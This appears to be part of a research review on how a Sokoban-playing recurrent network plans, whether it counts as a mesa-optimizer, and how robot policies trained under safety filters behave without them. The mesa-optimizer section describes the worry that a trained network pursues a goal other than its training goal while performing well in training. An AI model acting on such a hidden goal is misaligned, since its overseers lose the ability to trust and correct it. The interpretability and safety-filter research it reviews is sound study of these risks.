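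Sokoban also has no opponent, so an agent's plans never have to allow for a reply. Bush and colleagues did a preliminary study of a DRC(3,3) agent in Mini PacMan, where ghosts chase the agent through a maze. They found little sign of the concept that had represented the agent's steps in Sokoban. After some experimentation, they could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but it was unclear whether the network stored directions at single squares, spread them over neighbouring ones, or didn't store them at all. The predicted paths often led to a nearby goal, such as a pill that lets the agent eat ghosts, and changed more often than in Sokoban. They report probes only for the agent's movements, so the results don't show whether the network predicts where the ghosts will go.

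## How the Sokoban agent extends, prunes and chooses plans

Probes can show a route in the Sokoban agent's memory, but not how the network built it or why it dropped another. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, studied the weights of the DRC(3,3) agent from the 2024 study. They published a revised version in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the source of the ablation example near the start. They explain in detail how a box's route starts, grows, fails or is chosen over another, though they say much less about how the agent avoids pushes that are possible but fatal.

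### Where the network keeps its routes

The agent's memory has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel and labelled most of them. A box-down channel, for example, is strongly active at the squares from which the agent will later push a box down.

To test the labels, they edited the channels at 10,000 moments of play and counted how often they could make the agent take some other action:

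| Channels | Number | What they hold | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box paths | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave each square | 86.3% |
| Agent paths | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave each square | 53.2% |
| Combined paths | 29 | Two or more of these directions together | – |
| Next action, local | 4 | The next action, stored at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | The next action, copied to every square | 99.7% |
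| Objects | 8 | Mostly the targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | – |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear | – |

The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels are unsurprising, because the output layers read the action from them. The score for box paths is more informative, because those channels represent pushes that may be many steps away. Editing the box and agent paths together succeeded 88.1% of the time.

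The first three rows make up the 59 path channels from the earlier ablation. Erasing the values stored in these channels did far more damage than erasing those in the other 37 (57.6% against 10.5%). The network therefore keeps most of its long-term plan in the path channels and can largely recompute the rest from the current board.

Some path channels specialise in the next 10 steps and others in roughly the 40 after that. The network needs both kinds because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The short-term channel then holds the first box's direction while the long-term channel holds the second's. Once the first box has passed, the network copies the second box's direction into the short-term channel.

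The labels are approximations. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from the objects on the board and the agent's future moves. For box-path channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real activations, compared with 21% for predictions from the objects alone. Future moves therefore explain much, but not all, of what these channels contain.

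### One box, two routes

Taufeeque and colleagues made a level to show how the network builds and chooses a route. A box in this level can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down.

The network updates its channels with kernels, which are small grids of weights. A 3 × 3 kernel computes a new value for each square from the old values at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. For the box-down channel at a square s, the update works roughly like this:

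down(s) ← squash[ k × down(s) + f × down(above s) + b × down(below s) + t × right(next to s) − w × right(s) − obstacle(s) ]

Here "down" and "right" are the activations of the two box channels, the single letters are positive weights, and "squash" keeps the result within a fixed range. This sketch leaves out the other two directions and the gates, which multiply several such sums together. It also leaves out the network's separate cell state, although replacing that state with its average at the start of every step lowered the solve rate by 21%.

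Kernels applied directly to the board image start the routes. In the box-down channel, they activate a few squares below the box and a few above the target. In the box-right channel, they activate squares to the right of the box and to the left of the target. Fragments of both routes are visible by the second tick.

The weights f and b then extend the fragments. If the plan moves a box down from the square above s, the box will arrive at s, and f makes the network more likely to plan another downward push from there. The weight b extends the plan backward. If the route needs a downward push from the square below s, the box must first reach that square, perhaps by a downward push from s, so b makes that earlier push more likely to be planned. The same channel can therefore grow a route forward from the box and backward from the target, as Bush and colleagues had inferred from watching plans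 develop.

Turns use the weight t, which passes activation between channels for different directions. It is smaller than the weights for straight lines, so a route tends to go straight until something stops it. A kernel reaches only one square in each direction, so a route can grow by about one square per layer. With three layers and three ticks per step, routes still grow quickly. In one 20 × 20 level, the fragments extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and target within the first four steps.

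The network also has to stop a route at the right place. The extension kernels spread activation onto the squares of the box and the target, where signals from the image and the object channels cancel it. Walls similarly produce negative values through the obstacle term.

The two routes now conflict at the box's own square, because the box can't move down and right at once. Each direction suppresses the others at the same square through the weight w and strengthens its own activation through the weight k. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. In their level, k is slightly larger for down than for right, which breaks the tie.

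A small difference is enough. Suppose both directions start at 0.50 and each subtracts half of its rival's value at every update. Let k be 1.55 for down and 1.50 for right, ignore the other terms, and limit the values to between 0 and 1. After three updates, down has risen to 0.63 and right has fallen to 0.45. After six, down is at 1 and right is at 0. (These weights are invented, but the competition in the network works on the same principle.)

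In the real level, the network chooses down over right at the box's square on the sixth tick, just before the agent's second action. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active, so the choice depends on suppression between these channels. This suppression acts only among the short-term channels, which lets the network keep a conflicting direction in a long-term channel for later use.

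The agent must also get behind the box. To push a box down, it has to stand on the square above and move down. One kernel converts the box's move into the agent's by copying activation from a box-down channel to an agent-down channel, shifted up by one square.

### Pruning a route that hits a wall

Both routes in that level work. In another level, a route growing backward from the target reaches a fork and wrongly continues straight, because the straight branch has the stronger activation. It hits a wall, turns, and hits a second wall.

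The wall square then acquires a strong negative value. In the formula, a negative value at a neighbouring square makes the f or b term negative, which lowers the activation at s. The extension kernels carry this reduction back along the route, square by square, to the fork, where it weakens the straight branch enough for the other branch to take over. The new route then connects with the one growing from the box.

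The agent therefore uses the same weights to extend promising routes and to prune failed ones, depending on whether the values those weights pass on are positive or negative.

To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values near the second wall positive. The network then kept the branch and tried to connect the route through the wall. They repeated the intervention across 512 levels, at moments when part of a route had lost more than half its activation just after the value at a neighbouring square turned negative. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones.

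They attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative values in short-term channels, including competition between directions and "deadlock prevention heuristics". They don't say where those heuristics are or how they work.

### How widely the mechanism holds

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same structures in four more DRC(3,3) agents, trained from different random starting weights. They automated the labelling by testing how well each channel predicted future moves, and accepted a label only if the channel's AUC was above 0.95. (AUC is the chance that a square where the move will happen has a higher activation than one where it won't.) With this method, they found 28 to 36 channels for box and agent movements in each new network, and 38 in the original.

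All four networks had long-term and short-term channels, as well as kernels that extend routes in both directions. Most also had clear suppression between directions. The replication makes it unlikely that the mechanism was an accident of one training run. However, it compares weights and predictions, and doesn't repeat the edits that tested whether the original network relied on the mechanism. The clean kernel patterns are also averages, and many individual kernels in the original network don't match them.

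In the original training run, the weights between directions changed from weak mutual support to mutual suppression between about 10 and 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. The weights kept growing after that, but the pattern stayed the same.

The agent failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, even with extra thinking time, because the activation fades as a route gets longer. The kernels only had to carry routes across 10 × 10 boards in training, so they never became strong enough for longer ones. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 × 25 without further training.

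A larger multiplier can make the network worse at pruning. With a multiplier of 1.4, on a 40 × 40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and the network could not backtrack to try another route. A plausible explanation is that the network uses the same weights to extend and prune plans, so a change that helps preserve good routes can also preserve bad ones.

### Impossible routes and fatal pushes

Pruning works like a safety check against physically impossible routes. It rejects a route because of what lies at its end, even when the first few squares look promising. Avoiding deadlocks is a different task, because a push that causes a deadlock is physically possible and may even put a box on a target.

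Suppose a route moves a box to the right into a corner and then up to its target. Every square on the route is free, but to push the box up, the agent would have to stand on the square below it, which is a wall. A mechanism that checked only the squares the box passes through would accept this route. The kernels that convert box paths into agent paths could expose the problem, since they would place the agent's move on a wall square, but it is unknown whether the network uses them this way.

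Deadlocks that involve several boxes are harder still. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network plans for each box separately and has no unified representation of the puzzle's state. A good route for one box can therefore be disastrous for another. The network sometimes detects such conflicts, as it did in Bush and colleagues' corridor levels. But the known kernels don't fully explain how it decides which box to move first or when to switch boxes.

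The best evidence that the agent checks for deadlocks comes from the 2024 study, in which Taufeeque and colleagues edited the network's memory but seldom forced it into an obvious deadlock. For instance, the agent would not push a box against a wall if its plan later required moving the box away from that wall.

The paper also suggests that the network may have failed to follow the edit because its memory was contradictory, rather than because it had recognised a deadlock. Each edit changed only one square, so the rest of the memory still described the old route.

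The later findings about the kernels make this explanation more plausible. The squares around an edit still hold the old plan, and the extension kernels would keep feeding it back into the edited square. The wall example fits this well, since the later pushes in the old plan contradict the new one. But the same feedback should also make the agent resist harmless detours, so it doesn't explain why the agent would resist deadlocks in particular. A fair test would compare fatal and harmless edits that depart equally far from the original route, but the study's published success rates combine the two.

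The effect of thinking time provides evidence that doesn't depend on edits. Without it, the agent began one medium-difficulty level by pushing a box one square to the right, then blocked the way for a third box while trying to bring a second to its target. When given six idle steps at the start, the agent delivered the second box first, which left room for the other two, and solved the level.

*Pacing outside the box*, a 2024 post about the same research, also reports on the levels the agent solved only with six idle steps. On these levels, the idle steps made the agent place the first three boxes considerably later but hardly changed when it placed the fourth.

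However, this protection is unreliable. The agent solved one level from outside its training set with up to 16 idle steps but failed with 32 or more. Without forced pauses, it may also be rational for the agent to accept some deadlocks. According to the post, each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points, so solving fewer levels more quickly can earn a higher total reward. Training would then teach the agent to weigh the risk of a deadlock against the penalty for waiting, whereas a veto would rule out fatal pushes regardless of that penalty.

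In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also mention that when the network "sees a level is locked", meaning the level can no longer be solved, it walks in circles until time runs out. The network may recognise deadlocks after they happen, or it may wander because it has no viable route for its remaining boxes, without representing the deadlock itself.

No one has found a deadlock detector in the network that is separate from the values that guide its choice of route. The 2024 study trained probes for the next box, the next target, the next action, pacing and the value head's estimate, but not for whether the level was still solvable. A detector could be among the 21 unlabelled channels, some of which seem to matter more on difficult levels. Erasing the non-path channels had little effect, but the experiment erased only what they had stored, so a detector that worked from the current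 board would have kept working.

Even if such a detector exists, it probably can't rule out a route by itself. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that the unlabelled channels influence the agent's actions only through the short-term path channels. A deadlock warning would then lower a route's activation while other signals raised it, and those signals could outweigh the warning if they were strong enough. Similarly, the losing capture in the opening chess example kept 5% of the search's visits.

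### Does the agent search?

Researchers disagree about whether the DRC searches, that is, whether it chooses between several plans by their predicted outcomes. They disagree partly because they looked for the evaluation of plans in different places.

Bush and colleagues think the agent evaluates its plans, and they describe its method as resembling a parallel search in both directions. In some of their examples, it starts with a short route, finds it blocked, and replaces it with a longer one. In another, it changes which box it plans to push to which target. They acknowledge that these examples are qualitative. A network could also make these changes by repairing a single plan, without comparing two.

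The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search in this sense. Its probe for box movements sometimes showed a plan that the agent later revised, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of two plans at once and no mechanism for choosing between them. They had two further reasons for doubt:

- They found no values attached to individual plans. Probes that read the whole board could reproduce the value head's estimate almost perfectly, explaining 97.7% to 99.7% of its variance. Probes that read single squares explained only 41% to 79%, and their outputs did not look like scores for different routes.
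- The number of idle steps the agent needed to solve a level had little to do with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

The later work answers part of this. In the level with two routes, both appear in the path channels at the same time, and the weights used to choose between them are known. The earlier probe could easily have missed the conflict at the box's square, because it output only one direction per square. The mismatch with A* is also less surprising, because A* examines arrangements of the whole board, while the DRC extends routes for separate boxes in parallel. A level that is hard for one need not be hard for the other.

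The remaining disagreement is about value. *Interpreting learned search* compares the path channels' activations to a value function. The activations grow when a route connects to a target and shrink when it meets a wall. These increases and decreases spread along the route, and the activations determine which route the network keeps. If this is right, the 2024 study failed to find separate values because the network uses the same numbers to represent a route and to score it.

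The analogy is reasonable for blocked routes. A negative value at a wall predicts that the route will fail, and it changes the choice at a fork several squares away. The analogy is weaker when several routes reach the target. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the network normally settles on whichever route connects first and deletes the others, so the choice depends more on timing than on a comparison of outcomes.

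The DRC's search for a route for each box resembles breadth-first search, a textbook method for finding the shortest path through a maze. Breadth-first search extends every path one square at a time and stops when one reaches the goal. It doesn't score the finished paths, because the first to reach the goal is also the shortest. The DRC's route, however, is not guaranteed to be the shortest or even to work. Small changes that should be irrelevant, such as moving the agent by one square, sometimes alter which plan the DRC chooses.

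The evidence supports a limited kind of search, in which the DRC extends alternative routes, drops blocked ones and chooses one of those left. The evidence from chess is weaker, because two lines may affect Leela's choice without interacting inside the network. But the Sokoban evidence doesn't show that the DRC compares complete plans for all four boxes by expected reward, which is the comparison that would reliably prevent deadlocks.

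### Does it have a goal of its own?

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the idea of a mesa-optimizer in 2019. Training is an optimizer because it adjusts a network's weights to improve its score. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that is itself an optimizer, because it searches internally for ways to achieve a goal. The worry is that this goal could differ from the training goal, so that the network would perform well in training and then competently pursue a different one.

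*Interpreting learned search* identifies the DRC's planning process, describes the path activations as a learned value function, and concludes that the DRC is an actual example of this kind of agent. The slides for Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues' 2026 conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, make the same claim but more cautiously call the activations "sort of a value function".

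The internal value differs from the training reward. Training penalised every step, so the agent should prefer shorter routes, other things being equal, but the path activations contain no such penalty. To show this, Taufeeque and colleagues made a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares from a box to its target. They then wrote both routes into the network's memory, leaving out the last two squares of each.

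Both routes reached the target, and the network chose the longer one. That route had a higher activation when it arrived because it had been growing in a straight line. When the researchers left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter one, the network chose the shorter route. The network thus favors a route that is nearly complete, whatever its total length.

In ordinary play, all routes start from nothing and grow at about the same speed, so the shorter one usually finishes first and the agent acts as if it were choosing by length. Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference from the reward benign, and in most levels it probably is. But it could matter even without tampering, because turns pass on less activation than straight lines. A long straight route might therefore sometimes beat a shorter one with many corners.

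The network's value head predicts future reward, including the penalty for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that it does this by counting the active squares in the path channels. But the prediction only guides training, and the network doesn't use it to choose a route.

Whether the DRC is a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly the term is defined. The slides define it as an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer. The DRC meets that definition if growing and selecting routes counts as optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues also required the system to search for options that score highly on an objective represented explicitly inside it. In 2024, a commenter on *Pacing outside the box* raised the requirement of internal search and asked whether the extra time might only let the network recognise more complicated features. The path channels are strong evidence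 that the network does search internally. They are weaker evidence of an explicit objective, since the goal of getting boxes to targets is spread across the kernels that start routes at targets, extend them and stop them at walls.

Calling a network a learned optimizer may imply little about it, as an earlier result from the same line of research shows. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a small network that solves mazes by marking dead ends as negative and working back to each junction, until only the correct path is left. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says its range of goals is too narrow to reveal much about more capable systems.

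The same reservation applies to the DRC, although it is more complicated. It will plan a route to a target wherever the target is, but no one has found a part of it that could be changed to make the same planner pursue a different goal, such as keeping boxes off the targets. Editing the path channels imposes a route without changing the goal. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that researchers will be able to find, audit and correct the goals of language-model agents if those agents also search internally. That would be easier if the goal were stored separately from the process that pursues it.

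Each path activation concerns a single box, which matters more for safety than the missing step penalty. Most of the reward is the 10 points for finishing the level, which requires all four boxes to reach targets. A route can have a high internal value because it connects one box to a target, even if taking it would make the level impossible to finish.

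## Policies trained under a safety filter and run without it

Many robot controllers include a safety filter, a separate program that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces the unsafe ones before the robot carries them out. Neither Leela's search nor the Sokoban agents have a component dedicated to blocking dangerous actions. Engineers sometimes train a policy with a filter and then remove the filter because it is slow or needs information that the robot won't have. Experiments on these policies come closer than chess can to showing whether a student keeps its teacher's safety checks.

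### How a filter corrects an action

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained teams of simulated robots to cross an arena without hitting obstacles or one another. Their filter relies on a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while a robot is outside a safety margin and reaches zero at the margin's edge. For an obstacle, h is the gap between robot and obstacle minus a margin of 7.5 cm. In the simplest version, where an action is a velocity, the filter works like this:

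1. The policy proposes a velocity, u_proposed.
2. The filter tests whether h would shrink too fast. The rule is dh/dt ≥ −αh, with α set to 3 per second.
3. If the proposal passes, the robot carries it out unchanged. If it fails, the filter substitutes the permitted velocity u that minimises ‖u − u_proposed‖².

Suppose a robot is 30 cm from the edge of the margin. It may approach the obstacle at no more than 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 m/s. If the policy proposes 1.5 m/s towards the obstacle and 1 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.9 m/s and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. One time step (0.05 seconds) later, the distance h is about 25.5 cm and the limit has dropped to 0.77 m/s. The robot keeps slowing as it gets closer and never enters the margin.

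The filter picks the nearest permitted action, which may not be the best one for the task. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) call such filters short-sighted for this reason in *FAITH*. They also note that a strict filter cannot return an action when every available one is unsafe. A robot with momentum can get into that situation by moving too fast to stop. For such robots, Gadipudi and colleagues let the filter violate the safety rule slightly, at a steep penalty.

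### A veto inside a tree search

Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023), in *C-MCTS*, added a veto to Monte Carlo tree search. Their safety critic is a group of neural networks that predict how much cost an action will eventually lead to, where cost measures violations separately from reward. When the search reaches a new position s_t, t steps below the root, it prunes action a if

C_path + γ^t × Q_c(s_t, a) > ĉ

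Here C_path is the cost already incurred along the branch, Q_c is the critic's average prediction, γ is a discount on later costs, and ĉ is the total cost allowed. The search does not visit a pruned action below that position, however high its predicted reward.

If the networks in the critic disagree too much, the search discards their prediction and keeps the branch. Unfamiliar actions therefore pass the check by default. When Parthasarathy and colleagues set a strict limit on disagreement, the search discarded most of the predictions and the agent exceeded its cost limit.

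In one test, the agent had to cross a grid with unsafe squares, and wind along the top row sometimes pushed it down. The search used a fast model that left out the wind, so it could not discover this danger on its own. The critic had learned about the danger from a more accurate simulator. Over 100 episodes, C-MCTS avoided the windy route and never entered an unsafe square. An earlier method without the critic sometimes took that route and violated the constraint, even with about 2,000 times as many planning iterations.

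Parthasarathy and colleagues did not distil a policy from this search. A student trained on the search's visit shares would get only a zero as its target for an action pruned at the root, as with the forbidden castling move.

### Labels from dangerous states

Gadipudi and colleagues wanted to remove their filter because it handles the whole team at once. It needs every robot's position and proposed action, and it takes 16.9 milliseconds per step for 20 robots. A robot running its own policy takes 0.6 milliseconds and uses only what it can sense nearby.

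Policies trained under the filter work badly without it for two reasons. The filter turns many different proposals into the same safe action, so an unsafe proposal can earn as much reward as a safe one. Similarly, the loss never corrected the logits of masked moves. The filter also keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of escaping one.

The method has two parts. The first uses implicit Q-learning (IQL) to imitate the corrected actions that robots carried out during training, giving more weight to actions that led to higher reward. The second, off-support safety-filter distillation (OSFD), queries the filter in states that the robots may not have visited. In 40% of these states, the program places robots within 60 cm of an obstacle, a wall or another robot, and heading towards it. The rest are states from training, half of them randomly perturbed.

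In each state x, a simple controller steers every robot towards its goal and the filter corrects the result, which gives a label y_i for robot i. The loss is the squared distance between the policy's actions and these labels:

L_OSFD = E_x [ (1/n) Σ_i ‖π(o_i) − y_i(x)‖² ]

Here n is the number of robots still moving, o_i is what robot i observes, and actions are scaled to a maximum of 1. A further penalty applies when the policy's own action would break the filter's rule.

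To find out which parts mattered, the researchers trained five versions with three robots and tested them without the filter. Each figure is the share of 300 episodes (100 for each of three training runs) with at least one collision:

| Training method | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reward-learning algorithm | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL: imitation on ordinary states | 8.0% | 100% |
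| SAC and OSFD | 0% | 13.0% |
| IQL and OSFD (the full method) | 0% | 7.0% |
| OSFD alone | 0% | 2.0% |

Imitation on ordinary states removed most of the collisions in the familiar setting but none in the crowded one. Adding OSFD greatly reduced collisions in both. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dangerous states, because OSFD also adds a different controller's actions and the extra penalty. With three robots, the full method reached fewer goals than imitation alone (93.4% against 99.9%).

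Students that have no collisions in one setting can have very different collision rates in another. Gadipudi and colleagues varied the weight on OSFD from 10 to 100, and no version collided in the familiar three-robot setting. With 16 robots, the collision rate ranged from 36% at the lowest weight to 1.3% at the highest. Even with three robots, zero collisions in 300 independent episodes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

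Across six training settings, the full method had no collisions in 1,800 episodes when the robots sensed only their surroundings. Versions that observed the whole arena collided in up to 8.3% of episodes. The researchers also flew the policies without a filter on groups of three and five small drones. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the remaining flight, the policy steered two drones towards each other until they touched.

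In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tried to solve the same problem by filtering the robot's actions during training and rewarding the policy for proposing actions that already satisfied the safety constraint. They then ran a humanoid robot without the filter, and it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. When Gadipudi and colleagues tested their own version of this method, robots collided in up to 67% of episodes with three robots but in at most 4% with one. This is weak evidence against the original method, because Yang and colleagues designed it for single robots and trained it with a different algorithm.

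### When small errors stay small

Gadipudi and colleagues proved that imitation errors need not compound in collision avoidance. Suppose the unfiltered policy never exceeds the permitted approach speed by more than ν. Then

h ≥ −ν/α

at every later step, for any length of episode, provided that the robot starts outside the margin. With α at 3 and a margin of 7.5 cm, the robot can't hit an obstacle as long as ν stays below 0.225 m/s. Errors don't add up because the speed limit tightens as the robot gets closer, and inside the margin it requires the robot to back away.

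The policy must stay within that error in the states it reaches, and a low training loss ensures this only if the training data cover those states. In a separate check of robots with momentum, the typical violation of the filter's rule rose from 0.06 to 0.50 m/s² when the team grew from 3 robots to 16, although the policy and its training loss did not change. For such robots, the corresponding bound can use up most of the safety margin, so the researchers relied on tests.

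### Imitating a controller that plans

Model predictive control is closer to Leela's training because the teacher looks ahead. At each step, the controller plans a sequence of actions that satisfies its constraints, carries out the first, and plans again. A student that imitates it is trained on the chosen action but not the rest of the plan.

In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to fly a simulated drone through mazes by imitating such a controller. The controller used a map to plan 3.5 seconds ahead, while the network received only 32 distance measurements, the drone's velocity, and the direction and speed of the planned route. The researchers collected about 83,000 of the controller's actions.

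They also built a safety layer that filters the network's output through fixed calculations. At each moment, an ellipse contains the accelerations that will keep the drone in free space. The layer starts at the ellipse's centre and takes ten steps towards the acceleration the network proposes. Findeisen and colleagues proved that, with suitable step sizes, every step stays inside the ellipse whatever the network proposes. The guarantee no longer holds if the layer is removed. It also assumes that the drone moves as the model predicts, without gusts of wind.

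They trained one set of networks with the layer and another without it, then flew both with the layer on and off. Each cell covers 108 flights in six new mazes:

| Training examples | Trained with layer: on | Trained with layer: bypassed | Trained without layer: added | Trained without layer: off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 arrivals, 0 wall hits | 78 arrivals, 6 wall hits | 60 arrivals, 0 wall hits | 90 arrivals, 0 wall hits |
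| 20,000 | 90 arrivals, 0 wall hits | 54 arrivals, 0 wall hits | 102 arrivals, 0 wall hits | 90 arrivals, 0 wall hits |
| About 83,000 | 96 arrivals, 0 wall hits | 72 arrivals, 0 wall hits | 102 arrivals, 0 wall hits | 102 arrivals, 0 wall hits |

Bypassing the layer reduced arrivals at every training size, so the networks had come to depend on it. The loss helps explain this, because its main term compares the layer's output with the controller's action, while the term for the network's own proposal has only a tenth of the weight. The wall hits are less informative, since all six happened at one bend with networks from a single training run.

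The networks trained without the layer never hit a wall in these mazes. But on 72 further mazes, the networks trained on the least data hit walls in 18 of 1,296 flights, or 1.4%. Adding the layer to these same networks prevented every collision.

Collisions are also a much looser test than the constraint itself, because a student can break its teacher's rule often and still rarely crash. Even after the networks were trained on all the data, the layer had to correct about two fifths of their proposals. Most of the corrected proposals were only just outside the ellipse, and many would have been harmless.

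### Adding a filter to a policy that never had one

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, instead trained robot-arm policies on human demonstrations recorded without a safety filter, then tested them with and without one. The tasks were sorting blocks beside a person, taking a block from someone's hand, and feeding (tested mainly on a printed face). Each combination of task, policy and filter setting had 30 trials.

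Without the filter, the policies violated the safety constraint in every trial and for 56% of the time on average. With the filter, they never violated it, and the success rate hardly changed (80% against 79%). A violation means moving too fast for harmful contact to be ruled out, which is far more common than an actual collision. The experiment shows that competent demonstrations may teach very little about a constraint the demonstrators were not following. Because these policies never trained under a filter, it can't show what a student keeps from one.

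A new filter can lead a policy into unfamiliar states. In the sorting task, the robot succeeded in 80% of trials with a filter that slowed it along its intended path, but in only 43% with one that pushed it off the path. Similarly, when Findeisen and colleagues added their layer after training, it brought the drone to a standstill in one maze. Because the drone's view then stayed the same, the network kept outputting an action that the layer reduced to zero.

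### Keeping the filter

These problems are a reason to use the same filter during and after training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained under a filter may come to rely on it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats this reliance as part of the design, and its policies learn to work with the filter and avoid unnecessary corrections. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also evaluates its agents by their performance with the filter on.

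*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a permanent filter need not limit what an agent can achieve, although engineers have often worried that it does. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which always returns a safe action and never changes one that was already safe. An action counts as safe if it is certain to leave the agent in a state from which it can still avoid failure forever. The agent must also start in such a state, the environment's rules must not change, rewards must be bounded, and the filter must stay on after training.

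A policy that proposes only safe actions passes through the filter unchanged, so it earns the same reward as it would without the filter. Every filtered agent behaves safely, so none can earn more than the best safe policy. The highest reward under the filter therefore equals the highest reward any safe policy can earn. A learning algorithm that approaches the best reward under the filter also approaches the best safe reward, though the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

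Oh and colleagues tested this with a simulated car on two tasks, with five training runs each. One filter simulated the car's next action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely. It prevented every violation during training, and the final policies earned at least as much reward as those trained without a filter. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations.

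Real filters are rarely perfect. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the filter for a humanoid robot and kept it on during operation. They cite the theorem but say it gives no guarantee for a learned filter. In a simulated walking task, the robot stayed out of protected areas in 99.95% of 4,096 episodes and earned 97% as much reward as an unfiltered policy. The unfiltered policy stayed out in 80.4% of episodes, but it had no safety training, so the difference doesn't measure how much safety a student loses when its filter is removed.

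The theorem covers the policy and filter together, so it does not show that the policy is safe without the filter. If the filter replaces an unsafe proposal with the best safe action, the policy earns the same reward as if it had proposed that action itself. A policy can therefore be optimal under the filter and crash once the filter is removed. The SAC policies trained with a filter collided in 98.3% of episodes when run without it.

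### Obeying a constraint and computing it

Yang and colleagues say that their policy "internalizes" the safety constraint. This could mean that the policy violates the constraint less often, or that it works out internally whether an action would violate the constraint and chooses accordingly. Counting collisions can establish only the first, because a robot that had learned just a safety prior, such as slowing down near any object, would also have few collisions.

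There is some evidence that Gadipudi and colleagues' student networks learned a more general rule. They trained with three robots but had no collisions in teams of up to eight, so they can't have memorised particular scenes. However, their input already includes the value of h for every nearby object and the direction in which it changes. For robots that can change velocity instantly, these are the main quantities the filter uses to set its speed limit, so a student may need only a little arithmetic to obey that limit. Because h is already in the input, finding it in the activations with a probe would prove almost nothing.

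When two robots approach each other, the filter's correction for one depends on what the other is about to do, which the first may not be able to observe. Gadipudi and colleagues proved that no policy can match the filter's labels exactly in such cases. The robots can still avoid each other if each takes responsibility for half of the constraint, so a student can satisfy the constraint without reproducing its teacher's calculation.

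Findeisen and colleagues' drone is a harder test because its network doesn't receive the map or the ellipse of permitted accelerations and must infer danger from the distance measurements. The drone's frequent small violations are what one would expect if the network approximately copies the controller's actions, but a slightly inaccurate internal check could also cause them.

Neither team looked inside its networks, so it is unknown whether the students check their actions. Activation patching could help to settle this if a researcher inserted the activations that represent a nearby obstacle while the robot's path was clear. If the network computes the constraint, the robot should reduce its speed towards the supposed obstacle to about the permitted limit and keep its sideways motion unchanged. If the network has only learned to be generally cautious, the robot would slow in every direction.
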